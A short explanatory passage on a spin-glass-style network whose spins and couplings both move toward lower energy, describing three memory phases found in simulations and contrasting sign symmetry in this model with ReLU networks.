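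Both spins and couplings tend to move towards lower energy, with some thermal noise. In simulations, Kemuriyama and colleagues found three phases, which they relate to memory. In one the network can learn a pattern and recall it, in another it can learn but not recall, and in the third it can do neither. The couplings keep changing along with the spins, so the network can also partly lose a learned pattern.

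The symmetry is justified in this model because the sign of a neuron is only a convention. A neighbour receives the product of the neuron's value and the coupling, which stays the same if both change sign. In a ReLU network, the next unit receives the product of a weight and an activation that can't be negative, so zero has a fixed meaning and the sign is not a convention.
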